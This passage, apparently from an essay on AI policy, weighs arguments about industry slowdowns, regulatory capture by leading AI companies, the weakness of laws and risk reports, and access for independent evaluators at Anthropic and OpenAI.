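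Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has suggested that an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary, pointing out that Meta delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). No law required the autumn's restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives his view some support. But those restrictions don't show that companies would accept a limit that set them back much more, or that a developer further behind would do the same. In the race model, weak teams have the least to lose by cutting precautions.

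Other critics think the leading companies want regulation because it would protect their business. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) rejects the charge in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* and considers the company's fears sincere. The researchers Max von Thun and Kristy Loke say in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the concerns are genuine but that commercial worries also play a part. They note that cheaper Chinese models are putting pressure on the American companies, and von Thun warns against letting those companies form a "safety cartel".

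Both motives can be present, and a commercial motive would not make a limit ineffective. Large companies have a reason to keep a rule that hurts small rivals more than it hurts them. If every frontier run had to begin with a simulated attack as expensive as OpenAI's, the cost would burden small developers most. The race model omits this possibility because its teams can gain only by lowering their own safety. The greater danger with such a rule is that large companies would choose limits that suit them, whether or not those limits keep agents contained.

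Laws have other weaknesses. Amodei complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far more slowly than AI. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the proposed rules but doubts that they have enough force. A company could write a risk report that met the legal requirements without revealing much. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework for a California law and a separate policy of its own.

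Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. With that access, evaluators could see whether a developer had evidence before it loosened a limit. Mowshowitz reports that the companies are letting evaluators in but not yet giving them the full access promised, partly to protect intellectual property.
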